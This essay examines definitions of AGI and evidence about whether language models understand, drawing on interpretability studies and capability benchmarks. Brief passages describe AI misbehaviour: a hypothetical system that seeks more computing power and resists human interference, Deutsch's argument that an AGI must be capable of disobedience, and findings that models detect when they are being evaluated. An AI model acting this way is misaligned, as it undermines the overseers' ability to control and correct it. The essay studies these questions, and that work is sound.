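Herd thinks people who disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity are often talking about different machines. Economists and technologists tend to imagine a tool with many uses, while people who are worried imagine something with aims of its own. Herd says "AGI" originally meant the second kind. That fits Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, which required autonomy, but not Gubrud's earlier one, which required only that machines could replace people. Herd thinks fights over words polarise people, so he proposes "artificial sapience" or "sapient AI" rather than defending the old meaning of "AGI". Sapience in his sense includes self-awareness and agency but, unlike Brandom's, doesn't require a community whose members give and ask for reasons.

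He considered several other names and had an objection to each.

| Term | Herd's objection |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | It doesn't firmly imply agency, and it sounds more distant than the first self-teaching AI |
| Parahuman AI | It suggests something too much like a person |
| Self-aware agentic AGI | It is clumsy |
| Artificial sentience | It suggests feelings and moral worth |
| Agentic AGI | It leaves out active understanding, awareness of context and goal-directed learning |

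One reader replied that nobody needed a new term and that people should instead be precise about who does what. The reader wrote that city planners, not AI, design cities, using software to analyse survey data about which streets are safest. Herd answered that he was concerned about future systems. A system that answers the question "how could this city be designed better?" is different from one whose goal is to design a better city. The second might seek more computing power to produce the best possible design, and might try to stop people interfering.

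Herd's answer shows why the distinction matters, but it also weakens the case for the word "sapience". His city-designing system is dangerous because it pursues a goal, and "agentic" already conveys that. Active understanding would make the system better at pursuing the goal, and so more dangerous. Helen Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, likewise recommends being as specific as possible when predicting how AI will change things.

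Another reader objected to Herd's aside that our species may have named itself *sapiens* out of vanity. The reader argued that we are plainly exceptional because we have changed the planet so much, but was less sure that a word rooted in "wisdom" described the difference.

By May 2024 Herd found "sapient AI" too vague. In *What's a better term now that “AGI” is too vague?* (2024), he asked for alternatives and listed more of his own. "Universal AI" was technically what he meant, but it sounded like a machine that already understands everything rather than one that could learn about anything. A reader suggested "Artificial Open Learning Agent". Herd seems to have preferred "superhuman entities" in the end.

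His account of the ability also changed. In November 2025 he wrote that the original post was out of date and that he hadn't been satisfied with it. He now described active understanding as a set of skills for managing one's own thoughts. People learn these skills through practice and, because they are habits, rarely notice them or write them down. A model trained on text would therefore have few descriptions of them to learn from. In 2023 he had thought developers might supply the process through a fixed script of prompts. He now thought models might need to learn continuously, as people do, though he feared this could be easy to add.

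The newer account is more believable, but it fits less well with the claim that the process works on any subject, because habits can be narrow. An accountant who checks every figure at work may repeat gossip without checking it.

### Deutsch's sharper line

The physicist David Deutsch also ties general intelligence to an activity. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and the essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argues that the ability to create new explanations distinguishes people from other animals and from existing programs. People do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses.

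The criticism resembles Herd's search for things that don't fit, but the guessing requires more. A careful person might notice that eggs don't fit with fur and reject the report of eggs. Making sense of both required a new explanation, that the platypus belongs to a branch of the mammals that split off before the others began to bear live young.

Deutsch thinks a system either has this ability or lacks it. He compares gaining it to a change in how people wrote numbers. The Romans needed new symbols for ever larger numbers, whereas ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write any whole number. A small change made a limited system universal. Similarly, he believes that a mind that can create explanations at all can create any explanation a mind could grasp, given enough time and memory. On this view, passing more exams does not bring a machine closer to AGI.

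He also explains why this ability is hard to specify in advance. Suppose programmers want a system that can explain dark matter, and they check its output against a list of explanations they would accept. If the system prints one of them, it has created nothing new, because the programmers had already thought of it. Examiners can still judge an explanation after they see it, as scientists do with each other's work.

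Deutsch's all-or-nothing claim is the weakest part of his view. It is easy to prove that ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but nobody has proved anything similar about minds. Many people also never produce an explanation that is new to science. Deutsch can reply that ordinary learning is creative, since a child has to guess what adults mean by their words. But current language models might meet that lower standard.

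In a public conversation in 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Deutsch whether he would be convinced by a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so and why it chose the problem. Deutsch agreed that he would. The mathematical proofs of 2026 partly meet this test, because some of them contain new ideas, but people usually chose the problems.

Who chooses the problem also matters to Deutsch because he thinks an AGI would have to be capable of disobedience. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that a mind that can criticise any idea can also criticise its instructions, and that a mind unable to criticise its instructions would be limited in what it could think. If he is right, an AGI couldn't be a perfectly obedient tool.

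### Could an oracle understand without being an agent?

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks disagree. They accept that language models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task. But in a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately when asked and otherwise does nothing. They think such a system would be intelligent, and see no reason to believe that intelligence requires autonomy just because people have both. Johnson reports their view that more autonomy doesn't make a system more intelligent, though it does make responsible design more urgent.

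Will Conner replied at Daily Nous that the four authors' answer needed much more detail and argument. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. Someone who holds this view might call the oracle intelligent but would deny that it is generally intelligent, and the example gives them no reason to change their mind. Conner also says that the view would make language models incapable of general intelligence even in principle. That doesn't follow, because engineers might be able to build a language model that forms new goals.

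The dispute is easier to assess if we separate choosing a goal from choosing the means to it. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026) points out that solving a problem includes finding the plans and smaller goals that lead to a solution. A driverless taxi would be useless if its passenger had to specify every turn. Similarly, when an oracle can't answer a question from what it already knows, it has to decide what to look up, what to calculate and when to start again. An oracle that could handle almost any question would therefore need a good deal of agency in choosing the means.

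An AGI defined by active understanding wouldn't have to choose its own questions. A mathematician who works only on problems her colleagues bring her may be less independent than one who picks her own, but she is no less intelligent. An oracle can have Conner's "new goals" if these include the steps towards an answer, but if they mean purposes of its own, he needs a further argument that general intelligence requires them. The same applies to Herd, whose process of simulating and checking requires a system to manage an inquiry but not to decide what the inquiry is for.

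Some inquiries require action. Caldwell couldn't have settled the question of the eggs from a library. But an oracle could recommend an expedition and leave people to decide whether to send one.

In practice, keeping an oracle from becoming an agent may be difficult. In 2024, Herd described how easily someone could turn one into an agent by asking it what an entity with certain goals would do next, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. Software that carries out the answers and reports the results is a harness. Herd predicted that people would deliberately make such systems agentic, long before agency emerged by itself, because agents are more useful. This has largely come true. A machine can therefore understand without being much of an agent, but its developers have strong reasons to make it more agentic.

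### How the expectations of 2023 have fared

Herd guessed in 2023 that GPT-4 might be too weak to gain much from repeatedly testing and improving its own understanding, but that GPT-5 or GPT-6 might manage it with better memory and some added structure. The evaluation group METR provides one of the longest records of how well agents do at extended work. It gives agents tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person needs. It then fits a curve of roughly this form to each model's results:

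P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, for example, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours and 20% of the time on tasks of 108 hours. The horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, and the model may take much less time.

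Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours for the best model of February 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used new, harder tasks with checkable answers and found a 27-hour horizon for the best public models in November. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year.

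The exact figures are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. But the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's estimates of human completion times were off by as much as those times typically vary between people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that AI systems have almost as little trouble with 30-minute tasks as with 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

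Even so, an agent could hardly complete a long programming task without noticing its mistakes, finding missing information and revising its plan. These results are good evidence that agents can now do much of what Herd described, at least in software. Developers did this mainly by training models to reason at length, which fits his later view of the process as a learned skill better than his original idea of a script.

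The evidence is weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) adds that there were few such tasks and that the models are improving. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

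Ordinary work is also harder than METR's tasks. METR (2026) describes its tasks as self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that horizons in real work are far shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. At an 80% success rate, he puts them at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These figures look low partly because 80% is a demanding standard, but the forecasts he compares them with use the same standard and are 33 and 41 times as long.

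Herd also expected awareness of context. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This is a kind of awareness, but a model could do it by noticing that test questions are unusually tidy, without thinking about its own situation.

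Awareness of context should also include knowing what a user wants. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very low in wisdom. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems and then has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's judgement, but together with METR's results it is evidence that a model can be excellent at checking a program and still poor at checking whether anyone asked for it. That counts against Herd's suggestion that the abilities he grouped under "sapience" would be hard to build separately.

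There has been no clear jump of the kind Herd expected either. METR's horizons have grown very fast, but across many models rather than in a leap when one model acquired a new ability. The nearest thing to a jump is the speed-up described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. And this was AI helping a company build later models, not a single system teaching itself.

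Lasting self-teaching has made the least visible progress of any part of Herd's proposal. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write study notes on a passage and then train on them. It then correctly answered 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But it got worse at earlier passages as it learned new ones, a kind of interference Herd had named as an obstacle. Agents can avoid this interference by keeping notes in a harness, as Astra did in its games, and that may be enough within a single long task.

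Whether such an agent falls on the AGI side of Herd's line depends on how long its learning has to last. If it only has to correct its understanding during one task, current agents qualify in much of software and in some games. If it has to become permanently better at a job through its own experience, as a new employee does, keeping notes may partly achieve this, but nobody has yet shown that notes are enough across the range of subjects people learn.

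## What has been found inside language models?

METR's tasks and ARC Prize's games test an AI system from the outside. Developers can also look inside it and read all of its adjustable numbers. But no programmer chose those numbers, so reading them doesn't reveal what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what computations a trained network performs. Their results are evidence of what a model has learned, which Vannacci's description of the model's training left open.

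A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, usually several thousand long, and each layer of the network updates the numbers. One part of each layer brings in information from earlier words, so the list for "bank" changes if the text has mentioned mud and fish. Another part adds associated information, such as the city a landmark is in. After the last layer, the model converts the final word's list into a score for every possible next word.

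Researchers study the lists in between. They can train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict some fact from a list, such as whether the text is about a politician. They can also intervene by changing a list while the model is running and seeing how the output changes.

Beckmann and Queloz use results of this kind to distinguish three tiers of understanding:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, such as a bridge's name, a description of it and a photograph.
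- State-of-the-world understanding connects things with facts about them, and keeps track of the facts as they change.
- Principled understanding replaces many memorised cases with one rule that covers them all.

### Concepts as directions

In the toy example of the rattlesnake and the tiger, each number stood for one thing, either deadliness or speed. In real models, a concept usually corresponds to a direction that involves many of the numbers. Suppose a list has only two numbers and the direction for "bridge" is (0.6, 0.8). To measure how strongly the list (3, 4) involves bridges, one multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results: 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The list (4, −3) scores 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so it does not involve bridges, although neither of its numbers is zero.

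A list of 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Models seem to use these extra directions to represent more concepts, which causes some interference between them. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list from a few items in a very large set. They label each item, or feature, by looking at the texts that activate it.

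In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its highest values occurred only for that bridge, not for other bridges or famous landmarks. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

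The intervention shows that the feature can affect what Claude writes. It is weaker evidence about how much the feature normally affects it, because the feature never reaches ten times its maximum in ordinary use. The labels also need some caution, since Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 study in which sparse autoencoders found interpretable features even in untrained networks with random weights.

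Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic's customers were using at the time. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that many of the same features were active each time. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model answered with the word for "cold" in the language of the question.

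We would not expect this behavior from a model that had learned only which words tend to occur together in each language. The sharing is limited, though, because English still serves as a kind of default. Lindsey and colleagues also found that features overlapped more between languages in Haiku than in a smaller model.

### A board the network never saw

The best-known evidence for the second tier comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

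In the version Li and colleagues used, Black can open at C5. White's disc on D5 then lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. A list of moves doesn't show colour changes, so anyone following the game from it has to work them out.

The researchers trained the network only on such lists, from 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data didn't include the rules or a description of the board. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. To check whether it had memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy, leaving out all games that opened at C5, about a quarter of the possible games. On test games, this copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

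Probes could work out the whole board from the network's lists of numbers. The best ones got only 1.7% of squares wrong, but they were small neural networks themselves. Simpler probes, which looked for a single direction for each colour, got more than 20% wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Simple probes that looked for directions for "current player" and "opponent" instead got over 99% of squares right.

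The researchers also altered the network's internal representation of the board. Suppose that, after Black opens at C5, they change D5 in that representation from black back to white. C6 was a legal reply only because D5 was black, so White could no longer play it, but could now play B5, D3 or F5. If the network relies on this representation, it should stop predicting C6 and start predicting the three new moves.

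Li and colleagues made 1,000 changes of this kind and compared the network's predictions with the moves that were legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the network unchanged. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have been retrieving similar positions from its training.

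Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the study with seven language models of more varied designs, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned similar representations of the board. The task was still Othello, which Beckmann and Queloz compare to the fruit fly in biology because a board with 64 squares and no hidden information is much easier to track than the world.

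For facts about the world, the best evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly added "Austin". Part of the computation went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". The model also used a direct route from Dallas to Austin at the same time.

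### Could the information go unused?

A sceptic can object that a successful probe shows only that information is present. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this with a climate model. A suitable program could find jet streams in its simulated winds, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams.

Li and colleagues' own results show that the problem is real. Their probes of an untrained network misclassified about 26% of squares, whereas always guessing "empty" would have misclassified about 47%. An untrained network therefore contains a good deal of information about the board, but does not use it to find legal moves.

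Beckmann and Queloz give three replies:

- The trained network stores the board in a simple form. This makes the information easier for later layers to use, but doesn't show that they use it.
- The directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so they roughly reproduce the layout of the board. This is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues found traces of the same layout in random data, and nobody has shown that the network relies on it.
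- Changing the internal board changes the moves. This does answer the objection, because the network couldn't respond correctly to a change in information it wasn't using.

The third reply works only where somebody has done the experiment. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing the feature will change the model's behaviour. This suggests some features with convincing labels have little effect.

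The sceptic could also point out that changing a simulated jet stream would change a climate model's forecast. The interventions therefore show that the Othello network uses a working model of the board, but they don't show that such a model is enough for understanding. On Grimm's account, the network goes some way towards understanding, since its moves are right for positions that would have arisen if things had been different. If understanding also requires being able to explain the rules, the network doesn't qualify, because it can only output moves.

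### From memorised sums to a method

The experiment behind the third tier used an even smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which is 13 hours past a full turn, so the answer is 13.

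There are 12,769 such sums (113 × 113), and the researchers used 30% of them for training. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late improvement grokking.

The network had learned to add numbers by treating them as turns around a circle. The number 55 becomes a turn of 55/113 of 360°, or 175.2°, and 71 becomes a turn of 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is a full turn plus 41.4°, the turn for 13. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

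The network does this with numbers, by representing each turn by its cosine and sine. These are the horizontal and vertical positions of the point it reaches on a circle of radius 1. The network then uses a rule from school trigonometry, cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b. For 55 and 71, this gives

(−0.997 × −0.692) − (0.083 × −0.722) = 0.690 + 0.060 = 0.750,

which is the cosine of 41.4°. A similar rule gives the sine. Finally, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its turn and the total. The right answer, 13, scores 1.

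On this circle, however, 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to 13's score of 1 to tell them apart reliably. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five faster circles, on which each number turns 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far. The number 13 still scores 1 on each, for a total of 5. The number 14 is now far from 13 on most of the circles, and if all five count equally, its scores add up to about −2.

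Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the computation. Removing any of the five circles made the predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five circles made the predictions slightly better, apparently because the rest was mostly noise.

They also found that the network began to form the method after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before its accuracy on new sums improved. During that time the memorised answers still interfered, so someone who looked only at the network's answers would have missed the method. Training included a penalty for large internal numbers. The method needed smaller numbers than the memorised answers did, so the penalty gradually removed the memorised answers.

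A short method replaced thousands of separate answers, which is a clear case of what Wilkenfeld means by understanding as compression. The understanding is very limited, because the network can't explain the method or apply it to anything else.

Beckmann and Queloz add that the method is fixed once training ends. They call this crystallised understanding, as opposed to the fluid understanding needed to find a new principle during a task. They doubted that language models had much fluid understanding because the models did poorly on the ARC puzzles, but Astra's results have made that evidence largely out of date.

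### From a toy network to a deployed model

The other objection is that a method found in a tiny network may not exist in a large one. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work for one simple task, and that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks. The tiny network also trained repeatedly on the same few thousand sums, whereas a language model has to learn arithmetic from whatever examples occur in its training text.

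*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined how three ordinary language models, each with six to eight billion parameters, add numbers. It found that the models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 as points on a kind of spiral. One direction records roughly how large a number is, and circles record where it falls in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle for 10, for example, 37 and 47 share a position because both end in 7.

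To check that the models use the spiral, the researchers replaced a model's list for one number with another number's list, reconstructed from the spiral alone. This moved the model towards the other number's answer about 86% as strongly as copying the whole list did. The reconstruction worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

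Lindsey and colleagues found a different combination of methods in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum at about 92, and another computes the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also appeared in texts with no written sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The model had memorised the single-digit sum, as most people have, but could use it in different contexts.

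When someone asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This is a good explanation of how to add, but it isn't the method the researchers found inside the model. A model's explanation can therefore be evidence that it understands a subject, even if the explanation is wrong about how the model got its answer.

These results only partly answer the objection. Larger models also represent numbers on circles and combine several partial results. But in the larger models examined so far, a single method has not neatly replaced memorised answers, as it did in smaller ones.

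### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Some are general methods, others are shortcuts or memorised text, and many run at the same time. Beckmann and Queloz compare the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ widely in expertise and mostly work alone.

Even the Othello network works like this. From about the middle of the game, it often finds the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its internal board is fully correct. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses shortcuts when few squares are left, since most empty squares are then legal moves. But altering the internal board still changed its moves correctly in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the shortcuts supplement the board rather than replace it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) says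 the network usually updates the board first and then predicts moves from it.

A model's mixture of mechanisms matters more when the mechanisms disagree. Beckmann and Queloz describe studies in which researchers found a circuit that correctly tracks whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. One valid argument is that all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits. Another valid argument has the same sort of structure but includes the absurd premise that all vegetations are institutions. A model is less likely to accept the second because mechanisms that respond to how plausible the sentences are can overwhelm the logical circuit.

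Beckmann and Queloz think the mixture makes it harder to say a model understands, because even a long run of correct answers can't show whether the model used a unifying principle or a collection of shortcuts. People use shortcuts too, but they can notice when one has failed and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases.

This worry is partly right, but seeing how the parts of a subject fit together doesn't have to come from one mechanism. A person who adds 36 and 59 by the school method and checks the answer with an estimate understands addition better for having both methods. The two paths in Claude work together in much the same way. The model's understanding is in doubt when a worse mechanism overrides a better one, as it does with the apples.

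Some of the apparent disorder may also come from the researchers' tools. Small networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but their method looked far messier than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that it looked messy because researchers had analysed it with mathematics suited to addition. The network was multiplying by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. Similarly, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that addition circuits that had looked quite different share one abstract method.

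Beckmann and Queloz also thought that models seemed to lack central control, but a finding from July 2026 makes this less clear. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic report finding a small part of Claude's internal activity whose contents the model can report, hold in mind on request, use for intermediate steps of silent reasoning and pass on to many other computations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the small share of brain activity that people can describe and control, while the rest goes on automatically.

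In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss what the finding means for consciousness. For understanding, it is enough that the results of separate mechanisms can come together in one place, where the model could compare them. That would give a model some of the unity that the committee seemed to lack, though it doesn't guarantee that the model will use the better mechanism's result.

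Nobody yet knows how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture of the computation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were among the successes. Anthropic says that even on short prompts its method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand each result. A long proof or a day of programming involves thousands of words of reasoning, far more than anyone can trace this way.

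## Do language models pass behavioural tests of understanding?

Most evidence about whether language models understand anything still comes from their behaviour. Since a model may have trained on questions like those in an ordinary exam, several groups have designed tests meant to catch systems that give right answers without understanding. The best-known of these tests date from 2025 and were run on models that are now old. In 2026, AI systems also settled famous open questions in mathematics, which is a very different kind of evidence.

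### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. An examiner who hears the right definition can therefore be fairly confident that the person's haikus will have the right form.

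A model might define a haiku correctly but misunderstand haikus in a way that no person does, and then its definition would show very little. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but chose words that didn't rhyme when asked to write in it. It then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

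"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When asked whether a given example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The paper reports this last failure rate as 0.55 because it doubles the figure so that pure guessing scores 1.

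A second test needed no human graders. A Claude model correctly answered that two people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents are second cousins. The researchers then asked it to write and answer a related question. In its question, someone at a family reunion tells another guest, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." The model answered that the two guests were third cousins. This is right, because the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both guests, and people who share great-great-grandparents are third cousins. But when the researchers asked the model to grade this answer, it marked it wrong. Across all the models, such grading failed about 31% of the time.

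These results show that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can use a concept. They are weaker evidence that the failures are unlike human ones, because Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think people wouldn't make but don't measure how often people make them. Some economics students can also define a Nash equilibrium but miss one in a table of payoffs.

The paper's measures also rank the models differently. GPT-4o was the worst model at recognising whether its own examples fitted a concept, scoring 0.64, where 1 is no better than guessing. But it did better than most on the test with related questions, scoring 0.46. Gemini 2.0 showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.09 on the first test and 0.86 on the second. If both tests measured a general lack of understanding, we would expect them to rank the models in roughly the same order.

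Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on the leading models of 2026. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, almost always judged their own examples consistently but did badly on the related questions.

### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitational force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also explains tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses don't.

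In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits, as Kepler's laws do, would also learn the Newtonian forces that explain them. They used the same type of network as a language model, but trained it only on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were nearly perfect. They then trained it a little further on a small sample of the true forces and had it predict the rest. A network that already represented the force, or the masses and distances that determine it, should have needed only a few examples.

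The model's answers were poor. The researchers used software to search for a formula that fit them, and it found a different nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the answers of a simple program that was given the true masses and positions.

They found something similar in Othello. Networks that almost always chose legal moves often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This qualifies the earlier evidence that such networks contain a model of the board. The networks may contain information about the board, but they don't reliably use it when they learn a new task.

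*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated labels, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary coordinates, and added small errors during training so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the last two positions, which are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, the network represented the force almost exactly.

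The network that saw 100 positions made better predictions than the one that saw two, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to error. Training the 100-position network to predict therefore did not favour learning Newton's law. These results weaken the idea that such networks can learn only surface patterns, though people imposed the two-position limit that led to the law. They also support Vafa and colleagues' main point, that excellent predictions don't prove a network has found the cause.

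Newton's law of gravitation appears many times in language models' training data, so the test is whether they can recognise where it applies. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with a number called an "outcome" for ten of the positions. The outcomes were the strength of the gravitational force, but the prompt didn't say so. The models had to predict the outcomes for the other positions.

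In the sample prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 0.00002908. The sun is at (0, 0), so the square of the distance is 26.06² + 7.01², or about 728. Multiplying this by the outcome gives 0.0212, as does the same calculation for the next known outcome. Anyone who notices that the product is constant can fill in the whole table. At (−20.28, −15.66) the squared distance is about 657, so the outcome should be 0.0212/657, or about 0.000032. Most of the models' answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, but it is a good example of a system failing to use a law that it could almost certainly have recited.

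### Can newer models find an unfamiliar law?

The closest test to a retest on models from 2026 is harder than the original. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds with invented physics. Some contain invisible particles, and in one the force periodically reverses direction. For several rounds, a model places particles and watches how they move. It must then submit a program that predicts new movements and an explanation in words. To pass, the program must have an error below 10% and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1 on a human-written marking scheme.

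| Model | Worlds passed at the first attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Opus 4.7 passed more worlds. Wiemann and colleagues think that GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust its numbers instead of looking for a different one. The average explanation scores, 0.59 and 0.61, are too close to show this by themselves. Better evidence is that GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, although its predictions continued to improve. Opus 4.7's explanations kept improving up to 16 rounds.

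The test compares models with each other but not with physicists, so we can't tell from it whether 50% is a good score. But the jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is a reason not to draw lasting conclusions from the models of 2025.

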